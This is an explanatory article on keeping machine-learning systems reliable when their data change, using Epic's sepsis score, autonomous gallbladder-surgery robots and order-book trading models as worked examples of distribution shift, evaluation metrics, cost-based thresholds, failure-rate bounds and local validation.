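# Making machine learning reliable when data change: clinical decision support, surgical robots and automated trading

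## What these systems do and how their data can fail them

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. Engineers choose a general form of model and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded answers in a set of training data. Hospitals and trading firms already run such models, and researchers have built experimental surgical robots that use them. A wrong output can lead to an untreated infection, a cut to the wrong vessel or a large trading loss within seconds.

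A model is reliable if it keeps performing well enough for its purpose in actual use, where conditions rarely match the training data exactly. Patients, tissues and markets change, people sometimes tamper with the data, and some values are missing or wrong.

### Three systems, from data to decision

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better the sooner treatment starts. Many US hospitals therefore run a sepsis warning score inside their electronic health records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) examines one such score, from the records company Epic, at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the northeastern US. The model uses the age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and drugs given that staff have entered in the record.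 It is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The hospitals trained it on about 250,000 past visits. Every 15 minutes it computes a score from 0 to 100 for each adult patient. In routine use, a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert, and a clinician decides how to respond.

The surgical robot acts on the patient directly, with no clinician in between. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated one step of gallbladder removal, in which a duct and an artery are clipped and then cut. They used imitation learning, which trains a controller to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings. Two research assistants steered the robot through more than 18,000 demonstrations of 17 small tasks on gallbladders from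 34 pigs, while the system stored camera images and instrument positions 30 times a second. Some demonstrations deliberately start from a bad position so that the data include recoveries from mistakes. In operation, one model turns the current images into an instruction in words, such as an order to move the left gripper closer, and a second model turns the instruction into movements of the robot's arms.

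Trading programs act faster still. The Dutch regulator of financial markets, the AFM, found that several firms it supervises used machine learning on a large scale. Their models predict the price of a share or future from the order book, the exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell. They do not use company earnings or other fundamentals. Software first condenses the book into features such as the ratio of purchases to sales and the recent price trend. The model continuously updates its predicted price, which activates a trading algorithm. According to the AFM, data from the last second or microsecond have the most predictive value. The regulator warned that its findings do not represent high-frequency trading in general, and the algorithms it found could take only a limited range of actions.

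### Distribution shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the thing to be predicted. In the hospital, X is the patient's record and Y is whether the patient develops sepsis. For the robot, X is the set of camera images and Y the correct next action. For the trading program, X is the order book and Y the next price move. The training data follow some joint distribution P(X, Y), which specifies how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one in use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

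P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and P(X|Y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) formally sets out the usual types of shift, which differ in which probabilities change and which stay the same.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A hospital that opens a geriatric ward gets more old patients, but an 80-year-old with a given set of vital signs has the same risk as before. In a quiet holiday week the order book is thin, but a given imbalance between buyers and sellers still precedes the same price move. The project page of *SRT-H* (2025) shows the surgical robot performing well in one demonstration with red dye imitating blood, although the training images contained nothing like it.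 Abnormal anatomy is a bigger gap in the training data. Hansen and colleagues discarded about 10% of the tissues because of it, for instance when an artery branched or crossed the duct. The controller never trained on such tissue, so its behaviour there is unknown.

In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common but its signs do not change, so P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Wong, Currey and colleagues found sepsis in 2.2% of visits at one US health system and 7.1% at another (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). If patients with sepsis looked the same at both systems, and patients without it did too, this would be pure label shift. An example in trading is a falling market in which downward moves are more common but still follow the usual signs. The robot would undergo label shift if its gripper missed more often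 in use than in the demonstrations, making a corrective instruction the right one more often.

Label shift also changes P(Y|X), because a given set of symptoms is more likely to mean sepsis where sepsis is common. By Bayes' rule, a rise in prevalence from 2.2% to 7.1% multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis by about 3.4, so multiplying all the predicted odds by that factor corrects them.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) that a new outcome rate cannot explain. Dutta and colleagues applied three widely used definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits and classified 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of them as septic. If a hospital switches definitions, the correct label therefore changes for some patients whose condition has not changed. In the robot's demonstrations, the operators always clipped and cut the left tube, typically the duct, first. If the left tube were the artery, a similar image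 would require a different action. In a market, a large number of buy orders may precede a price rise until competitors learn to trade against the pattern, after which it precedes a fall. A lasting change of this kind in how prices behave is called a regime change.

These types overlap, and which one applies depends partly on the model's inputs. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that diagnoses thickened heart muscle from an electrocardiogram. Body mass index affects both the disease and the electrical trace. If the new patients are heavier, the disease becomes more common and the same trace indicates a different chance of disease. If the model also has body mass index as an input, the relation between inputs and disease stays the same, and the change in patients is only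 covariate shift. In one of their simulations, 40% of the training cases had a trait that acted like body mass index. A model without the trait as an input did worse than random guessing once that share passed 80%. They chose that scenario to make the effect visible, and in another one leaving the trait out made almost no difference.

### Accidents and adversaries

All the shifts above can happen by accident, with no particular connection to a model's weak points. An adversary looks for those weak points. If a model fails on one input in 100,000, the failure is rare in ordinary use, but someone who can find that input and submit it at will can cause the failure every time.

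Let f be the model and L the loss, a measure of how bad an error is. Ordinary testing estimates the average of L(f(X), Y) over the data. Testing against an adversary instead requires the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over every change δ that the adversary can make to the input x. This maximum depends heavily on which changes the analyst allows for. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) similarly point out in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* that methods which prepare a model for the worst case within a fixed distance of the training data guarantee nothing beyond that distance.

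An adversary can also mislead a model without touching its inputs directly. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* describes a case cited by the regulator, in which promoters used social media and fake analyst videos to drive up Chinese funds traded on Nasdaq before the shares were dumped. A program that reads only the order book would have received genuine orders from deceived investors.

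Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which are examples they set aside before training. As Subbaswamy and colleagues note, developers usually get these examples by splitting one dataset, so the training and test data come from the same distribution. A high average score then shows that the model works on data from that distribution, but it is weak evidence that the model will work at a different hospital or in a different year. It is also weak evidence that the model will withstand an adversary, because one disastrous input in 100,000 barely changes the average.

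In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They trained the models on scans from four locations in France and the Netherlands. Accuracy was more than 10% lower on scans from Ljubljana and Lausanne than on new scans from the original locations. The researchers argue that no model can remain reliable under every possible shift in the data, so a model should at least give a high estimate of uncertainty where it is likely to be wrong.

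### Missing, noisy and biased values

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. A value is missing completely at random when the gap is unrelated to any value, recorded or not, as when a laboratory technician drops a tube, a camera skips a frame or a network loses a price update. Such gaps reduce the amount of data but do not bias what remains.

A value is called "missing at random", a rather misleading term, when its absence depends only on recorded values. If nurses draw blood for a certain test mainly from patients with a recorded fever, the patients with results are not typical, but an analyst can use the recorded temperatures to correct for that. Similar gaps occur when a price feed lags during periods of high recorded message volume, or when an instrument blocks the camera's view at known arm positions.

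A value is missing not at random when the chance that it is missing depends on the value itself. A patient in extreme pain may be unable to give a pain score. Blood can cover the robot's lens just when the bleeding matters. A dealer may withdraw its price quotes because the price has just jumped. The analyst cannot tell from the remaining data how large the distortion is, and so needs outside knowledge of why the values are missing.

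Unless values are missing purely at random, a missing value can carry information about the patient, which is called informative missingness. A missing blood count, for example, may mean the clinician saw nothing worrying. Mass General Brigham filled blank oxygen entries with "room air", a reasonable guess if staff record oxygen mainly for patients who receive it, and left all other gaps for the model to handle. A tree model can branch on whether a value is present, so it may learn clinicians' ordering habits along with the physiology. If those habits then change, the result is a distribution shift.

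Missing data can also distort an evaluation. Epic advised hospitals to discard first-hour scores for patients with no blood count yet, because those scores varied too much. Wong and colleagues followed that advice, so their accuracy figures leave out between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Values that are present can be wrong in two ways. Noise scatters readings on both sides of the true value, as when a thermometer varies by a tenth of a degree or a position sensor jitters. Bias pushes readings in one direction, as when a blood-pressure cuff is too small and reads high, a camera sits two millimetres off its assumed position, or a clock stamps every trade late. Averaging more readings reduces noise but not bias, and a large biased dataset can be worse than a small one because people trust it more.

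### Measuring performance

The sepsis score also serves to explain the basic performance measures. Dutta and colleagues report results at a threshold of 9 out of 100, which they chose to balance missed cases against false alarms. Scaled to 1,000 visits and rounded, their figures give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 187 | 211 |
| No alert | 5 | 784 | 789 |
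| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that trigger an alert, here 24 of 29, or 82% before the counts were rounded. Specificity is the share of non-cases that trigger none, here 784 of 971, or 81%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 24 of 211, or 11%, so staff would have to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 visits that the score classifies correctly, here 81%. It is a poor guide when the outcome is rare, because a program that never raised an alert would reach 97% and miss every case.

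The same measures suit a trading model that predicts whether a price will rise, with predicted rises in place of alerts. They suit the robot less well, because a movement is not a yes-or-no answer. They still apply to parts of its task, such as recognising a missed grasp.

All of these figures change with the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89.

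A score can rank patients correctly by risk without giving accurate probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the condition. A sepsis score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. With the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.05, larger than the overall sepsis rate of 0.029.

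Shifts affect these measures differently. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table, the positive predictive value is about 25% when the sepsis rate is 7.1%, but about 9% when the rate is 2.2%. The AUROC doesn't change, because multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor preserves their ranking, but the model is now miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in published clinical models. Calibration got worse over time in all 11 studies that checked it, while discrimination, the ranking ability measured by AUROC, got worse in only 3 of 12. The review covered only studies that had tried to correct for a shift, so the counts probably overstate how often models in general decay.

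A steady AUROC is less reassuring when the mix of patients changes. About two-thirds of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' study were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, so many were easy to rank below the septic ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

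## Setting a reliability target for each domain

A hospital needs a target to judge whether a sepsis score is good enough to use, because it cannot tell this from an AUROC of 0.89. The target specifies the harm to avoid and how often the hospital can tolerate it. The people responsible should set the target before testing starts, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the system achieved. They can set it in five steps.

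1. Name the harmful event. It should be something that happens to a patient or a firm, such as a septic patient going untreated for hours, a cut to the wrong vessel or a loss above a stated sum. A wrong output matters only if it leads to such an event.
2. Work out who could catch the error before it does harm, and how fast. A nurse may suspect sepsis in a confused, feverish patient without any alert. A surgeon watching a robot has much less time. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, describe a robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits, with a speed limit of 50 millimetres a second. At that speed an instrument travels more than a centimetre in the quarter of a second that a person typically needs to react.
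3. Name the fallback state, which is the condition the system enters when people can no longer trust it.
4. Set a tolerable rate for the harmful event.
5. Check whether testing can show that the system meets this rate. If it cannot, the team has to change the design, restrict the use or openly accept the uncertainty.

The rate in step 4 needs a suitable unit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend failures per hour for software that continuously controls something dangerous. For a safety system that acts only in emergencies, they prefer the probability of failure on demand, the share of emergencies in which it does not work. For aircraft controls they suggest a rate per flight, since the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. A surgical robot's risk is also concentrated in a few moments, such as the cut, so a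 rate per operation makes more sense than a rate per hour. For the sepsis score, the natural unit is the share of septic patients it misses. A trading firm might count how many times a year its losses exceed its limit, and use the probability of failure on demand for a pre-trade control, an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market.

The target failure rate should come from an analysis of the whole setting in which the software works. In civil aviation, the target for critical systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Similarly, if surgeons use a robot for 100,000 operations a year, a rate of one serious injury per 1,000 operations means 100 serious injuries a year.

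Current practice is another reference point. Littlewood and Strigini cite robotic surgery as a field where humans already fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. That argument is weaker for a step that surgeons rarely get wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that an alarm system's effect on safety depends on its display and staff training as well as its errors. A hospital therefore has to set its target for the score and the clinical response together.

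### How the domains differ

The table compares the three systems. The times are rough orders of magnitude.

| | Sepsis score | Surgical robot | Trading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from error to harm | Hours | Less than a second to a few seconds | Less than a second to minutes |
| Reversibility | Partial: staff can still start treatment, but organ damage may remain | Low: a surgeon can repair some injuries but cannot undo a cut | Low: the firm can sell a bad position but seldom recovers the loss |
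| Delay before the true outcome is known | Hours to days, and the answer depends on the definition of sepsis | Seconds for visible bleeding, days for a bile leak | Seconds for a price forecast, months for whether a strategy still works |
| Who might manipulate the data | An intruder in the record system, or staff who change how they record care | Someone with access to the robot's network or video feed | Any market participant who can place orders or spread false news |
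| Safe stop | Withdraw the score, tell staff and return to ordinary checks | Stop in a way that suits the current step and hand over to a surgeon | Cancel open orders, then reduce or hedge the positions |

The factor in the fourth row affects how well a measured failure rate predicts failures in use. Few people would gain from manipulating a sepsis score, so its past error rate is a fair guide to ordinary use. A trading program's past error rate predicts its future errors poorly, because competitors can profit from any weakness they find.

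### Why stopping is not always safe

Whether stopping is a good fallback depends on what happens next and who can take over. A lift that stops between floors is safe for a while, but an aeroplane is not safe if its engines stop in flight. The system must be able to reach its fallback state from any situation, and there must be enough time to detect the fault and hand over before harm occurs. With clinical decision support, a hospital has hours to do this, so a person can manage the whole process. With a surgical robot or a trading program, software usually has to act first, and a person takes over afterwards.

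A sepsis score can stop at any moment because clinicians can still diagnose sepsis without it, as they did before it existed. But staff may not notice that it has stopped. At the threshold that Dutta and colleagues used, about 79% of visits trigger no alert, so a failed score is hard to distinguish from a working one that has found no cause for an alert. A nurse may take the lack of an alert as reassurance and check the patient less often. The fallback therefore needs a visible notice that the score is unavailable, and staff who still know how to screen patients without it.

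The danger of halting a robot in the middle of a dissection depends on the step. Before the gripper touches anything, the robot can simply stop. If the gripper is pulling on a duct, freezing keeps the duct under tension, while letting go may drop the tissue out of reach. If the robot has just cut an artery and the clip is loose, the patient bleeds while the robot stands still. Designers therefore have to define a separate stopping action for each step, and a surgeon has to be close enough to continue from there. At higher levels of surgical autonomy, the surgeon has taken little part in the operation and also needs time to understand the scene.

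A trading firm that switches off its program still owns whatever the program bought. If it holds 100,000 shares at €50, a 3% fall costs it €150,000 while the program is off. Selling everything at once may push the price down and increase the loss. Stopping can also create a new risk. If the program has bought a share and stops before selling a related future that would cancel out most of the price risk, the firm carries the full risk of the share. The fallback therefore needs more than a shutdown function that cancels orders. Someone must also have the authority, the market access and a plan to deal with the positions.

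### Choosing an alert threshold from costs

For the sepsis score, the hospital also has to choose the risk at which the system alerts staff. Let p be the probability that a patient has sepsis, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the system alerts, the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP, because the alert is a mistake only when the patient does not have sepsis. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p · C_FN. Alerting is cheaper when

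p · C_FN > (1 − p) · C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alert are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is much worse, the threshold is much lower, and most alerts near it will be false.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of the rule that also counts the costs of correct decisions. C_FP is then the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correctly giving no alert, and C_FN is the extra cost of a miss compared with a correct alert. Costs need not be money, but they must all be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found inconsistent baselines in a widely used set of loan data, where the cost table gave different costs for refusing a good customer and refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it counted the staff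 time spent on false alerts but not on true ones.

The harm from delayed sepsis treatment is hard to quantify, but clinicians can often say how many needless assessments they would accept to catch one more case. Suppose they answer 19. With a false alarm as the unit, C_FP is 1 and C_FN is 19, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. For a patient with an 8% risk, the expected loss is 0.92 from alerting and 1.52 from not alerting, so the system should alert. For a patient with a 3% risk, the expected losses are 0.97 and 0.57, so it should not alert.

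The same costs can be used to judge whether a set of alerts is worth having. Per 1,000 visits, the score that Dutta and colleagues tested produced 24 true alerts, 187 false ones and 5 misses, for a total cost of 187 + 5 · 19 = 282 units. Never alerting would miss all 29 cases, for a total of 551, and alerting for everyone would bring the total to 971. If overstretched staff would accept only four needless assessments per case, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%, the total would be 207 with the same alerts and only 116 with none. The hospital should then raise the threshold or do without the score.

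Researchers often report this comparison as net benefit, which is the number of true alerts minus the number of false alerts weighted by C_FP/C_FN, all divided by the number of patients. In the example with 19 needless assessments, net benefit is (24 − 187/19)/1,000, or about 0.014, which is equivalent to finding 14 cases per 1,000 visits with no false alarms. Net benefit can disappear in new patients. In *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* (2026), a model for septic shock had a net benefit of 0.343 on its development data but about zero in a group followed prospectively. A lower rate of septic shock in the second group may explain part of the fall, because net benefit cannot exceed the share of patients who have the condition.

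The rule assumes calibrated probabilities, which the sepsis score does not give, so the hospital has to find the score at which about 5% of patients have sepsis. Label shift can also change which patients should trigger an alert. Suppose a model gives a patient a 2% risk at a hospital where 2.2% of visits involve sepsis. At a hospital where 7.1% do, a patient with the same signs has a risk of about 6.5% and should trigger an alert, even though the costs and the 5% threshold are the same. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (2025) similarly warns that its best thresholds do not apply in real emergency departments, because 33.8% of its participants had sepsis, compared with 5–15% of patients in those departments.

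An alert is also a milder step than treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one threshold for ordering a test and another for treating without testing. A sepsis alert normally leads to an assessment, so the hospital should base the alert threshold on the burden of an unnecessary assessment, not the harm of giving antibiotics to a healthy patient. The harm from an error also varies. The tenth false alarm in a shift probably does more damage than the first, because staff begin to ignore alerts, and a missed case is worse in a frail patient than in a robust one.

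### Limits that do not come from average costs

The cost rule minimises the average cost over many similar decisions. This makes sense for alerts, since the hospital issues thousands of them and a single false alarm does little harm. The rule is unsuitable for setting the maximum force that a robot may apply, because gentle handling of other patients does not offset a torn artery in one.

The rule would also need probabilities that nobody can check. Suppose a tear is a million times worse than an unnecessary pause. The robot should then pause whenever the probability of a tear exceeds about one in a million, but no realistic test could show that a model's estimates are accurate at that level. The limit also has to work when the model is wrong, which is when its estimates are least trustworthy. Engineers should instead set the limit a margin below the measured force that the tissue withstands,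 and enforce it whatever the model predicts.

The limit on a trading firm's losses is a similar case, because a firm that has lost its capital cannot keep trading until later profits make up the loss. Suppose a strategy has a 99% chance each day of gaining €1 million and a 1% chance of losing €50 million. It earns almost €0.5 million a day on average, but a firm that has €40 million in capital and pays out its profits would have a 63% chance of going bankrupt within 100 days. The firm has to base the limit on what it can afford to lose, taking into account what it owes to clients and trading partners, and should not raise it because it forecasts high profits.

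### What a run of successes can show

Suppose a system passes every test. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large.

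| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied this formula to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients in the series.

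Kim and colleagues tested their surgical robot on eight gallbladders outside the body, and it succeeded on all eight. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* quotes Kim as saying that AI models "can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy". Eight successes show that the robot can do the task, but they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the team would need 2,995 trials without a failure. At ten trials a week, that would take almost six years.

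Counting tasks instead of runs does not help. *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos* (Iversen, 2025) reports that each run involved 17 tasks, which makes 136 completed tasks. If all of them were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.2% per task. But a full run needs 17 successes in a row, so a 2.2% failure rate per task again means a 31% failure rate per run. The tasks are not independent anyway, because those in one run share the same tissue, camera and lighting. Similarly, a trading program may place a million orders on a calm day, but they all depend on the same market conditions and provide very little evidence of how it would perform in a crash.

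A single failure makes the upper bound on the failure rate much higher. Yee and colleagues completed the operation in three of four live rabbits, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 75%. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials if none fail and about 4,700 if one does.

The bound is also easy to misuse. It does not mean that the robot probably fails 31% of the time, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against using such bounds to calculate expected cost. They recommend Bayesian statistics, which combines the test results with a prior, a description of what was believed before the tests. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected failure rate after eight successes is 10%. The Jeffreys prior, another common prior meant to express ignorance, gives 5.6%.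 With so few trials, the choice of prior strongly affects the estimate, so Winkler and colleagues argue for a prior based on real knowledge, such as results from similar devices.

### Why distribution shift voids the bound

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in actual use. Suppose one patient in ten has unusual anatomy, the trials exclude these patients, and the robot always fails on them. Its real failure rate is then at least 10%, even after 2,995 successful trials. More trials of the same kind would lower the calculated bound without making patients safer.

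Littlewood and Strigini describe reliability as a property of a product in a particular environment, and note that engineers have no general method for converting a result from one environment to another. In the rabbit experiments, Yee and colleagues had planned for a vision model to recognise the phase of the operation, but it stopped working with the endoscope used on the live animals, so a surgeon had to select the phase by pressing a key. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the sepsis score's performance also varies between hospitals, based on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals.

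Changing the software has a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only a long period of failure-free operation can rule this out. Retraining a model may change its response to any input, so its earlier successes are weaker evidence that the updated model is reliable. A trading firm that retrains its model every night never accumulates a long record for any one version.

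### When testing cannot reach the target

Some targets are easy to test. Dutta and colleagues had data on about 5,800 septic visits, enough to measure a sensitivity of 82% to within about one percentage point. A hospital can check whether the score misses more than a quarter of its septic patients.

Very low failure rates, however, are impractical to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years on average, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Without prior knowledge, 1,000 hours of failure-free operation justify only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Anyone who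 claims a million hours after such a test must have believed it almost as strongly before the test.

Faster testing can help some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3. A sepsis score or a trading model can also be tested quickly on years of stored data. Tests of a robot on real tissue cannot be sped up this way, and a simulation may not behave like tissue. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which is difficult for sepsis because three accepted definitions give three different answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after two decades and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt was now whether the test set-up and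 its "correct" answers could be trusted. They also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

If a team cannot show through testing that a machine learning model meets its reliability target, it can design the system to depend less on the model. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting critical safety functions into separate, simple subsystems. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, which did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants therefore needed other protection.

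Suppose the target for a surgical robot is one serious injury in 10,000 operations. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing the whole system would take 29,956 operations without a failure. Instead, the team could show that the controller makes a dangerous movement in fewer than 1 in 100 operations, and that a separate runtime monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous movements. Each claim needs 299 trials without a failure, and the team can provoke dangerous movements on purpose to test the monitor. If the two failures are independent, they occur together in fewer than 1 in 10,000 operations, although the confidence that both bounds hold is only about 90%.

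The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that failures are independent. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review, separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Blood on the camera lens would blind both the controller and any monitor that uses the same camera, but a force sensor would still work. The robot built by Yee and colleagues activates its electric cutting tool only after five checks. One requires the model's signal to be strong enough and another requires it to occur twice in a row, so a model that is confidently wrong would pass both. The operator also controls a switch that can still prevent the cut, if the operator notices the mistake in time.

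## Validating a clinical model at the hospital that will use it

A hospital that treats thousands of patients can measure a sepsis score's error rates within months. It must do this itself, because results from elsewhere reflect different patients and clinical practices. The hospital first defines the outcome and tests the model on its own stored records. It then runs the model on live data without showing staff the results, chooses a threshold, counts the alerts and checks how the model performs in subgroups of patients before deciding whether to use it.

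Epic's sepsis models illustrate each step. Epic released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Version 1 was a regression model, which adds up the patient's data with fixed weights. In 2022 Epic released version 2, the tree ensemble that Dutta and colleagues tested. Hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong and colleagues report that, by Epic's count in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

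### Defining the outcome and the prediction window

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At a threshold of 6, version 1 raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the septic patients. About one alert in eight was correct. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold would be appropriate for doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC.

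The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified septic patients by billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, but the patients who most need an alert are those whose sepsis has gone unnoticed. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because treatment had already begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

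A hospital should therefore write down in advance which patients count as septic, when their sepsis begins and how early an alert may come and still count as correct. Andrew Wong also led the 2026 study of version 2, in which Wong and colleagues used a standard definition called Sepsis-3. It requires a suspected infection and failing organs:

- Clinicians suspect an infection if they order a culture of a body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order.
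- Organs are failing if the patient's score on a standard scale of organ function worsens by two or more points between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

Sepsis begins when the patient first meets both criteria, and the researchers discarded every later score.

This definition excludes septic patients whom nobody tested or treated. It also credits the model for alerts that give clinicians no new information. To check for such alerts, the researchers moved the onset earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which clinicians use to assess suspected sepsis. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Version 2's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the site. Version 1 had been much less useful. Of the 2,552 septic patients in the 2021 study, it identified only 183 who had not received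 antibiotics in time.

### Testing on recent local records

The next step is to run the model on the hospital's own stored records. These should be recent enough to reflect current tests and treatments, and come from a later period than the records used for tuning. Epic recommends tuning version 2 on at least 35,000 visits, so a small hospital may need several years of data.

Published averages are a poor substitute for a local test. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 sets of results for the sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the range that Epic had reported, and chance could explain only 0.3% of the variation between them. An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show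 modest performance* that the studies mostly covered first-generation models and that the company already advises customers to validate and tune its models locally. All 11 sets of sepsis results did come from version 1.

The spokesperson also cited the 2026 study of version 2, which covered 227,091 visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model. To compare the health systems fairly, Wong and colleagues looked for the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of its septic patients.

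| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Sepsis rate among analysed visits | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, but its thresholds do not transfer between sites. Michigan would miss many more septic patients than Emory does if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and using Michigan's threshold of 14 at Emory would give staff there many more false alerts.

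MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, yet about four in five of its alerts are false. The reason is the low sepsis rate, as the formula for the positive predictive value shows:

PPV = (prevalence · sensitivity) / (prevalence · sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) · (1 − specificity))

In 10,000 visits to MetroHealth, 180 patients have sepsis, and 108 of them (60%) trigger an alert. Another 393 alerts are false, triggered by 4% of the 9,820 patients without sepsis. The positive predictive value is therefore 108/501, or 22%, which differs from the published 20% only because the inputs are rounded. In Oregon, 10,000 visits include 640 septic patients and produce 384 correct alerts and 1,123 false ones, so the positive predictive value is 25%, despite the lower AUROC. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate but kept its own sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value would be 51%.

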